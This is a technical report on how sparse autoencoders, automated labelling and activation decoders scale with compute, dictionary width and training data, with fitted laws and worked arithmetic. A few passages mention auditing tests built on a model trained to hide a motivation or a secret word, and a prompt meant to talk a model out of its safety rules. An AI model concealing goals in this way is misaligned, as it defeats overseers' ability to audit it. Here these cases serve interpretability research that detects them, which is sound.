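# How interpretability methods improve with compute and training data

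## What are the three methods, and what does it mean for them to scale?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. For language models, much of the work is about making sense of the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers have built three families of tools for this. Sparse autoencoders break the internal state into a short list of learned components. Automated labelling uses a language model to name those components. Activation decoders are language models that take the internal state as input and write about it in English.

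All three methods can improve with more computing power and data. How much they improve, and how much computing power and data that takes, matters because language models keep growing. If a method improves less and less as these resources increase, it may explain a smaller share of what a larger model represents.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors of the current token and the earlier ones to compute an update, which it adds to the current token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation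 has 4,096 numbers. The interpreted model, which papers also call the subject or target model, is the model whose activations someone wants to explain.

Early attempts to explain single neurons had limited success because most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

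### One activation, read three ways

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They recorded the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which it usually ends with "rabbit".

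A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would rebuild this activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, define the version they trained at OpenAI in two lines:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc produces one score for each dictionary entry, or latent. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. W_dec then adds up the directions belonging to those k latents, each weighted by its score, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. The number of latents in the dictionary is its width, n, and the number active for one token is its sparsity, k. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents. For the couplet, the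 output would be a short list of k entries for each token, such as "latent 8,112 at strength 3.1, latent 20,450 at strength 1.7" (invented numbers), which a person still couldn't interpret.

Labelling gives each latent a short description. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the interpreted model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short explanation. One latent was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Latents active on the couplet might get labels like "rhyming verse" or "rabbits". Each label can be reused for every later text in which its latent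 is active, so the amount of labelling grows with the number of latents in the SAE, regardless of how many activations people read.

Most activation decoders do not use a learned dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one called a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to the couplet. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the interpreted model. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and predicts the original activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know the right description in advance. English replaces the SAE's learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, and there is no separate labelling step.

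The NLA's text for the line break in the couplet described a humorous verse and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as a possible ending. It also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. To test whether the mentions of "rabbit" corresponded to anything in the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time.

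Other decoders answer questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a prompt from a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They rescaled the activations to match the size of the decoder's internal state, then added them to that state at the placeholders. With the couplet, one could ask which word the next line will end on. They trained this decoder, called an activation oracle, on questions whose answers they already had, such as questions about the instructions given to the model before a conversation. They also trained it to predict the text before or after an activation, which needs no hand-made answers.

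*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches in the predictive concept decoder (PCD). An encoder much like an SAE's picks 16 active concepts out of 32,768 for each token, and a language model answers the question using only those concepts. A separate labelling pipeline names the concepts. For a prompt meant to talk the interpreted model out of its safety rules, the active concepts had labels such as "explosives" and "violence". A reader can trace the decoder's answer to a short list of named concepts, which neither an NLA nor an activation oracle allows.

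### What can grow

Scaling a method means increasing one of its inputs and measuring how its quality changes. SAEs and decoders both train on activations, so both can be trained on more tokens. An SAE can also have a wider dictionary, and a decoder can be a larger language model or train on a greater variety of questions. Labelling usually involves no training, so scaling it means using a stronger explainer or showing the explainer more examples.

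Training compute puts most of these inputs into a common unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a neural network is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. Running the network forward uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which makes 4 more.

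An SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on activations of 4,096 numbers, has about 268 million parameters in its two matrices. Training it takes about 1.6 billion FLOP per token, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP for a billion tokens (own arithmetic, treating the SAE as an ordinary dense network). Producing the activations takes more compute. Running an 8-billion-parameter model forward takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 16 billion per token, ten times as much as training the SAE. Stopping at a middle layer halves that, and storing the activations for reuse spreads the compute over several SAEs.

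The rule needs adjusting for decoders as well. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. This avoids most of the computation for weight updates and brings the training compute nearer to 4 FLOP per parameter per token. An NLA needs more compute than the rule gives, because the verbalizer has to write several candidate descriptions of each activation to learn from.

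### How to tell whether a method has improved

Reconstruction quality is the most common measure. Normalised error is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, divided by the same quantity for a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the normalised error, so an SAE with a normalised error of 0.3 has an FVE of 0.7. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Published values are not always comparable. A forum post by StefanHex warned that some people average over the data before dividing, while others divide for each activation and then average.

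Good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful explanation. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could store every possible activation as its own entry and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. They consider it unfair to compare errors across dictionaries of different widths, because a wider dictionary has an easier task. Among other checks, they put the reconstruction back into the interpreted model and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. This downstream loss rises when the SAE drops information the model uses.

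The auto-interp score measures how well a label predicts when its latent is active. In the original method, simulation, a language model is given only the label and predicts how strongly the latent will be active on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues added variants that need less compute. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the latent anywhere, and in fuzzing, whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it.

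A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the explainer missed it. OpenAI saw the second effect in its early work on labelling neurons, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where average scores rose with the capability of the explainer. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) criticizes the measure as indirect and sensitive to choices made when generating the labels. A label can also score well even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every "stop" still scored well.

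The natural test for a decoder is its accuracy on tasks with known answers. In the Taboo test, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the decoder has to identify the word from the model's activations. The test is fairly hard to pass by accident because the word is stored in the model's weights and never appears in the text. Many other tests are weaker. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the text-inversion confound, in which a decoder reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text alone. An Anthropic post on activation oracles describes a related problem. A model's activations might encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion, and the oracle might draw the conclusion itself, giving an answer that is true of the user but misreports what the model had concluded.

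These measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that scores on some auditing tasks fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

### Power laws and the error that stays

When researchers plot the error of a neural network against its training compute, the points often follow a power law with a constant term:

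L = E + aC^(−b)

L is the error and C the compute. The constant E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain, according to the fit, however much anyone spent. The other term is the part that compute can remove. Its starting size depends on a, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. A small exponent makes progress very expensive:

| Exponent b | Removable error left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the removable error |
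|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 63% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1 million times |

I calculated the following example from the formula. Suppose a method has an error of 0.5, of which 0.1 is irreducible, and an exponent of 0.1. A thousandfold increase in compute reduces the error to 0.3. Another thousandfold increase reduces it to 0.2, and no amount of compute brings it below 0.1. Gao and colleagues' fit for SAEs on GPT-4 has an exponent of 0.084, so dictionaries improve at roughly this rate.

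The estimate of the constant E, the irreducible loss, may be unreliable. Gao and colleagues did not expect to need this constant, but included it because it made their fits substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise that no dictionary can capture efficiently. But a fit estimates E from the bend in a curve, far from the region where E would account for most of the loss. When the data cover only a few orders of magnitude, a high E with a steep slope can match the points about as well as a low E with a shallow slope. E is also specific to one type of method with particular settings, such as one value of k, and another method may have a different E on the same activations.

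### Why the curves do not share an axis

It is hard to compare how well the methods scale, mainly because their usual scores differ: reconstruction error for SAEs, prediction of where a latent is active for labels, and correct answers for oracles. We can't convert a drop of 0.05 in normalised error into an equivalent gain on Taboo, such as five points. SAEs and NLAs share FVE, but the same value means different things for the two. An SAE's reconstruction uses the exact strengths of latents that may have poor labels or none, whereas an NLA's reconstruction has to pass through words. An SAE's FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't account for the information its labels fail to convey.

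Three comparisons remain possible. The first is between the shapes of the curves, which show whether quality is still rising at the largest scale tested and how much each tenfold increase adds. These shapes can be misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the FVE of their NLAs rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps. This is not necessarily more favourable than a power law with a floor, because a power law with a small exponent is also close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis over a factor of ten or a hundred. The line for NLAs also has to bend eventually, since FVE cannot exceed 1.

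Shared tasks allow a more direct comparison. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor wins by identifying the motivation, and different auditors can get different tools. The game can show which tool helps more at the size its makers trained. To see which improves faster, researchers would need to test each tool at several sizes. Huang and colleagues came closer to this by training PCDs and SAEs on the same text at several token budgets and giving the concepts of both the same auto-interp test.

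The last comparison is of compute share, which is the training FLOP of an interpretability method divided by the FLOP used in the interpreted model's pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. We can use it to compare a dictionary with a decoder even when their quality scores aren't comparable, and to judge whether a developer has enough compute to use the method on its largest model. However, a share measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that, with k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider dictionaries to reach the same normalised error.

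## How does dictionary reconstruction improve with compute, width and data?

An SAE can lower its reconstruction error simply by using more latents for each activation, so errors are only comparable between SAEs that are equally sparse. This made early SAEs awkward to study, because nobody could set their sparsity directly. Training minimised the squared error plus a penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

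Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers had to choose a λ and train the SAE before they could count how many latents were active. The penalty also pulls every strength towards zero, even for latents that should be strongly active.

The TopK SAE that Gao and colleagues used avoids both problems. Because it keeps exactly k latents active, it can be trained on squared error alone. With 128 active latents per token, the error of TopK SAEs also fell faster with width than the error of SAEs trained with the penalty. A replication on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread confirmed a significant gain from switching to TopK.

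Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to and including GPT-4. For the GPT-4 series, they took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They used texts of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### The law for compute

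For GPT-4, the lowest error at each compute budget followed this curve:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the normalised error, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The plotted values of C range from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. The smallest SAEs lie off the curve.

| SAE compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Removable error | Total error |
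|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10^−7 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10^−5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 10^−3 (extrapolated) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 (extrapolated) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The values in the table are this report's own calculations from the formula. Ten times the compute removes about 18% of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times the compute. Halving it from the top of the plotted range would take about 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute and reduce the total error from 0.24 to 0.16. Few interpretability projects could use that much compute on one dictionary for one layer.

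### The law for width and sparsity

A second law gives the error of an SAE with n latents, k of them active, after training has converged:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4, the six constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term, the removable error, is a power law in n at any fixed k, with exponent β_n + γ ln k. Since γ is negative, widening the dictionary helps more when more latents are active. The second term, the irreducible loss, depends only on k and falls slowly as k rises. The law applies only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

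With k = 32, the exponent is −0.163 and the irreducible loss is 0.20. The table shows how this changes with k (own arithmetic):

| Active latents k | Exponent on n | Irreducible loss | Error at 131,000 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 512 | −0.279 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times as wide reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the removable error. Keeping the width at 131,000 and raising k from 32 to 128 reduces the error by about two-thirds as much, but a reader must then interpret four times as many latents per token.

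The last column is an extrapolation. The fitted plot's axis is marked from 10,000 to 100,000 latents, and Gao and colleagues left their 16-million-latent SAE out of this series because they did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

### Why the two laws have different floors

The compute law has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law has a floor of 0.20 at k = 32. If both laws were exact and described SAEs with the same k, the floors would be equal, because unlimited compute would be enough to train a dictionary of unlimited width to convergence. The best error for that budget would be the converged error.

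A difference in k probably explains some of the gap. At the top of its plotted range, the compute law gives an error of about 0.24. The joint law predicts 0.30 for a converged SAE with 16.8 million latents at k = 32, and an SAE that stopped early should not do better than a converged one. At k = 128 the joint law predicts 0.23, which is consistent with the compute law's figure. But k cannot explain the whole gap, because the joint law's floor would fall to 0.09 only if k were about 360,000 (own arithmetic), far outside the range where the law holds.

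The rest most likely comes from uncertainty in fitting such constants, since all of the compute law's data lie at errors well above its floor. The measured part of each curve is more reliable than either floor.

### Training to a budget or to convergence

The two laws also answer different practical questions. For the compute law, Gao and colleagues stopped training each SAE at the point that made the best use of compute, even if longer training would still have improved it. Language model developers choose model sizes the same way, because they mostly care how well the finished model predicts text.

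Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people train SAEs for their latents and reconstruction is only a means to that end. Greater width makes reconstruction easier, so a wide, undertrained SAE can have the lowest error for a given compute budget without having better latents. Training each SAE to convergence instead shows what a dictionary of a given width can do. Gao and colleagues suggest stopping somewhere between the compute-optimal point and convergence in practice.

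The choice also affects the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. This rate was about four times smaller for training to convergence than for a fixed compute budget. The batch size, or number of tokens processed in each step, substantially affected the compute law but had little effect on the converged error. A developer training to convergence could therefore use very large batches, which are easier to spread over many chips, without getting a worse dictionary. Most of the runs used batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work.

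In one sweep, dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. The number of tokens grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute to process, so training takes about 45 times the compute.

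This allows the joint law to be restated in terms of compute. If compute grows as n^1.65, an exponent of −0.163 on width becomes about −0.10 on compute. Going from 131,000 to 16.8 million latents at k = 32 would then take about 3,000 times the compute and remove a little more than half of the removable error (own arithmetic, excluding the compute used to produce the activations). Under the compute law, removing half would take 3,800 times the compute. The two laws give different error floors but similar estimates of the compute needed to get closer to them.

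The number of training tokens can't keep growing more slowly than the number of latents forever. A latent learns only from the tokens on which it is active, so each latent would get fewer examples on average as the dictionary widens, and at some width almost none. Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break before then, which would make very wide dictionaries take more compute to train than the law implies.

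### Scoring reconstruction and sparsity together

Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues used the older type of SAE in "Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning", a short post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They therefore needed a single score that covered both error and sparsity, and used the training loss with a λ of 5. They varied the width and number of training steps for SAEs on a four-layer transformer to find the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

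Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps, though they warned that this could change at larger budgets. They give no exponent in the text to compare with OpenAI's 0.084. Still, both groups found that width should grow faster than training data, even though Anthropic minimised a combined loss at a fixed budget and OpenAI trained to convergence.

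The combined loss can hide large differences in sparsity. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Conerly and colleagues mention cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1%, while the number of active latents fell by 30%. Two such dictionaries have nearly the same loss, although one gives a reader far fewer latents to look at. Losses with different values of λ aren't comparable, so the scaling law can't be used to choose λ. Anthropic's researchers picked the value that gave them the most useful features.

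### Dead latents

These laws use the total number of latents in the dictionary, but some latents never become active. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not been active on any of 10 million tokens. A dead latent takes up as much memory and encoder compute as a live one but contributes nothing to the reconstruction. It also tends to stay dead, because an inactive latent does not affect the reconstruction error, so training to reduce that error does not change it.

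The problem can grow quickly with width. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Latents | Dead | Alive (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The third SAE's dictionary was eight times as wide as the second's, but it had only a little over four times as many working latents. Plotting a scaling curve against nominal width would therefore make larger dictionaries look less effective than they are. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did nothing to prevent latents from dying in tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of them died, and the reconstruction error was substantially worse.

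*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports two remedies for dead latents. The first is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responds to the same pattern it writes into the reconstruction. The two directions can diverge during training. The second is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error, x − x̂. This loss has 1/32 the weight of the main loss and adds about 10% to the compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

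That SAE has about 15 million working latents, more than Templeton and colleagues' SAE with twice the nominal width. The starting directions alone don't seem to be enough to keep latents from dying. Anthropic's April 2024 training setup also used those directions, and Conerly and colleagues reported fewer than 1% dead latents with it. But when Templeton and colleagues followed that setup for Claude 3 Sonnet, a third of the latents died at a width of 4 million. The problem evidently doesn't always show up in small models.

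### How much of the data has to be new?

Reusing training tokens would reduce the storage needed for activations. One activation of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 kibibytes, so 1.28 billion of them fill about 9.5 tebibytes. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE can learn as well from several passes over a smaller set.

They trained 96 SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. The runs covered four widths, from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and three training lengths of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. For each combination of width and length, they tried eight sizes of stored activation set, from one large enough that no activation was repeated to one 1/128 as large, which the SAE went through 128 times. The number of training steps was the same for all eight sizes, so any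 difference in quality had to come from the variety of the data.

Very small sets did badly. With 32,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, an SAE that saw 1 million different activations 128 times each reached an FVE of 0.587, against 0.661 when every activation was new. But the gap closed quickly. With 16 million different activations, each seen eight times, the FVE was already within 0.005 of the best. For the longest training runs, these were the smallest sets that came within the same distance:

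| Latents | Best FVE | Different activations needed | Times each was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

Once a set of activations is varied enough, training on it repeatedly works nearly as well as training on fresh data. Koriagin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a feature appears in a fraction p of activations and the samples are independent, a set of U activations lacks it with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million activations would be missing from a set of 20 million about 14% of the time, and almost never from a set of 160 million (own arithmetic). Repetition helps the SAE learn the features in the set but can't add missing ones. Real activations from the same text are correlated, so the risk of missing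 a feature is higher than the model predicts.

The amount of varied data needed doubled each time the width doubled. This rate is approximate because the set sizes in the test were a factor of two apart. It is steeper than the n^0.65 that Gao and colleagues found, but their figure is for total tokens, not varied data.

Koriagin and colleagues then fitted a law to all 96 runs. It first converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

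N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. It is 103.3 × D^(−0.526), where D is the width, so wider dictionaries tolerate fewer repeats. The law for quality is then

FVE = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

The constants reproduce the measured values if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. For 32,000 latents, R* is about 17, so 40 million activations used 32 times each are equivalent to about 600 million fresh ones, less than half of the 1.28 billion tokens the SAE processed. The resulting loss of FVE predicted by the law is only 0.006, because the data term is already small by then (own arithmetic).

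The law's exponent on width is −0.486, much steeper than the −0.163 in the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32, but the two laws imply similar gains over the widths that Koriagin and colleagues tested. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents reduced the error by 0.07 in their measurements, and the GPT-4 law predicts a reduction of 0.09. The laws diverge only outside that range. For a further increase to 16.8 million latents, the Llama law predicts a reduction of about 0.03 and the GPT-4 law 0.12 (own arithmetic). Both could be right, since the interpreted models differ. But four widths spanning a factor of eight are too few to determine both an exponent and an error floor.

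The finding about repetition is better supported than these constants. The same levelling-off appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with two other types of SAE, and on mathematical text and Python code. At the same width and training length, the code needed 40 million different activations and the mathematical text needed 80 million. Each of the 96 main runs was done only once, so there are no error bars. Halving the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 often doubles the number of different activations required.

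Reusing activations saves compute as well as storage, because the interpreted model produces each activation only once. For the SAE with 32,000 latents, producing an activation takes about five times as much compute as training on it. Using 40 million activations 32 times would cut the total compute by a factor of about five. With 128,000 latents, where training the SAE accounts for more of the total, the factor is about two (own arithmetic from the paper's formula for the saving, excluding storage and data transfer).

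In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller amounts of data. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. Reconstruction with 25 or 50 million was generally very close to that with 500 million, and with 5 million it was only modestly worse. One SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, recovered 99.3% of the model's predictive performance with 5 million activations and 99.5% with 500 million.

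That comparison makes the task look easier than it is. The SAE had more than 1,200 latents active per token. The measure's baseline is also a model whose activations have all been set to zero, which predicts text so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, even though GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The paper's description of the runs is also hard to follow, because each activation is supposedly used once, yet the number of training steps is the same for every amount of data.

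In a stricter test, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of an SAE trained on less data with its closest counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, then counted the pairs whose directions were very similar. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a very similar counterpart after training on 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. The dictionary was still changing long after its reconstructions had nearly stopped improving, so anyone who wants to study individual latents needs more data than it takes for reconstruction error to level off.

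They also tried choosing a varied set of activations by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This gave worse reconstructions than a random sample of the same size. The method favoured unusually large activations. When it chose 5 million, their average size was 29% above that of the full data. Variety from sampling more text helps, but an SAE still has to train on the kinds of activations it will usually be used on.

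### Larger interpreted models

Each of the constants above comes from a single interpreted model. To see how they change with model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on models in the GPT-4 series whose pretraining compute ranged from roughly a millionth of GPT-4's up to GPT-4's own. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and also had worse exponents. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces the error more slowly on a larger model, and the extra width needed to match a smaller model's error grows as the target error gets lower.

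Other results also suggest that SAEs of a given width reconstruct larger models less accurately. Conerly and colleagues' SAE with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model had a normalised error of 0.16 with 33 latents active on average. The joint law gives 0.42 for GPT-4 at the same width and nearly the same sparsity. This comparison is loose because the studies used different layers and training methods. Koriagin and colleagues' tests allow a closer comparison between two models in the Qwen3 family, both with the same type of SAE and 32,000 latents. The best FVE was 0.796 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.743 for the one with 8 billion.

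Gao and colleagues held k at 32 in this test, which may exaggerate the problem. A larger model may represent more things about each token at once, so 32 latents would leave out more of them, however wide the dictionary. Letting k grow with the model might restore some of the lost accuracy, but people would have longer lists of latents to read.

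## Why do the returns to larger dictionaries flatten?

The fitted laws for SAEs contain a constant error that extra width does not remove. Part of the flattening may come from training wide dictionaries for too short a time. Many tests of the problem use Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its SAEs with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is about a quarter of what they would need by the GPT-4 convergence rule. But Gao and colleagues needed the constant even for SAEs trained to convergence, so something else must contribute.

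### Unstructured noise

An SAE compresses activations by reusing directions that recur. Random noise has no such directions, so if activations contain noise, as Gao and colleagues suspect, the returns to larger dictionaries would flatten.

To test how SAEs handle noise, some were trained on random vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. Their error scaled with width to the power of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for SAEs trained on the real activations. Making an SAE ten times wider would therefore reduce the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on the activations (own arithmetic).

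If an SAE's error comes partly from noise and partly from structure, a curve fitted to it would look like a power law with a floor, even though the noise error is still falling very slowly. Suppose the error is 0.4, half from each source, and the two halves shrink at these rates. Making the dictionary 1,000 times as wide would reduce the structured half from 0.2 to 0.03 and the noise half from 0.2 to 0.15 (own arithmetic).

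This test shows that noise could cause the flattening, but not whether real activations contain any. Anything else that SAEs compress as badly as noise would produce the same curve.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

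x − x̂ = Bx + r

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder r is the nonlinear error. If the SAE has no latent for a feature that has its own direction, a matrix B can predict the missing piece from the activation x. A matrix can't easily predict the errors on features the SAE has already learned, because those errors depend on which latents become active.

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half for an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The size of the error was easier to predict: a linear formula explained 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Noise of constant strength would not produce these patterns on its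 own.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error. At a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance, possibly in part because the widest Gemma Scope SAEs were undertrained. In other layers, where there were fewer SAEs to compare, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error at layer 20 to wider SAEs, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any width. They think this linear error is mostly dense content, such as noise, that a small number of latents can't capture, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. If so, noise explains only part of the error that remains as SAEs get wider.

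They checked this interpretation on artificial data, using an SAE's reconstructions as activations whose features were known. The estimate of dense content tracked noise added to those activations (correlation 0.98), and the estimate of the SAE's mistakes tracked noise added to its output (correlation 0.90). The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it relies on features having roughly the same arrangement as in a trained dictionary.

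The two kinds of error differed less in another test. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from the 16,000-latent SAE. The new SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained. Latents trained on the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on auto-interp than those trained on the linear error. If the nonlinear error contained almost no learnable features, the gap should have been larger. Restoring either part to the reconstruction improved the interpreted model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error also contains information that the model uses.

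They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. First, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a better combination of the same number of latents. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Poor selection of latents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit does not always find the best combination.

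The other attempt, which predicted the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, was more successful. Each SAE's outputs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, but most of the error remained unexplained.

### When a concept is a curve or a surface

An SAE assigns one direction to each latent, but some features need several directions. Researchers have found circular features in language models for cyclic concepts such as the days of the week. A feature that forms a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

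Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n evenly spaced latents with k = 1. For each activation, TopK selects the latent closest in direction. If the angle between them is θ, the best strength for the latent is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Each latent covers angles from −π/n to π/n, so the average error is

error = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ π²/(3n²)

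| Latents on the circle | Normalised error (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, but the dictionary learns no new concept. With k = 2, four latents pointing up, down, left and right would reconstruct every point exactly.

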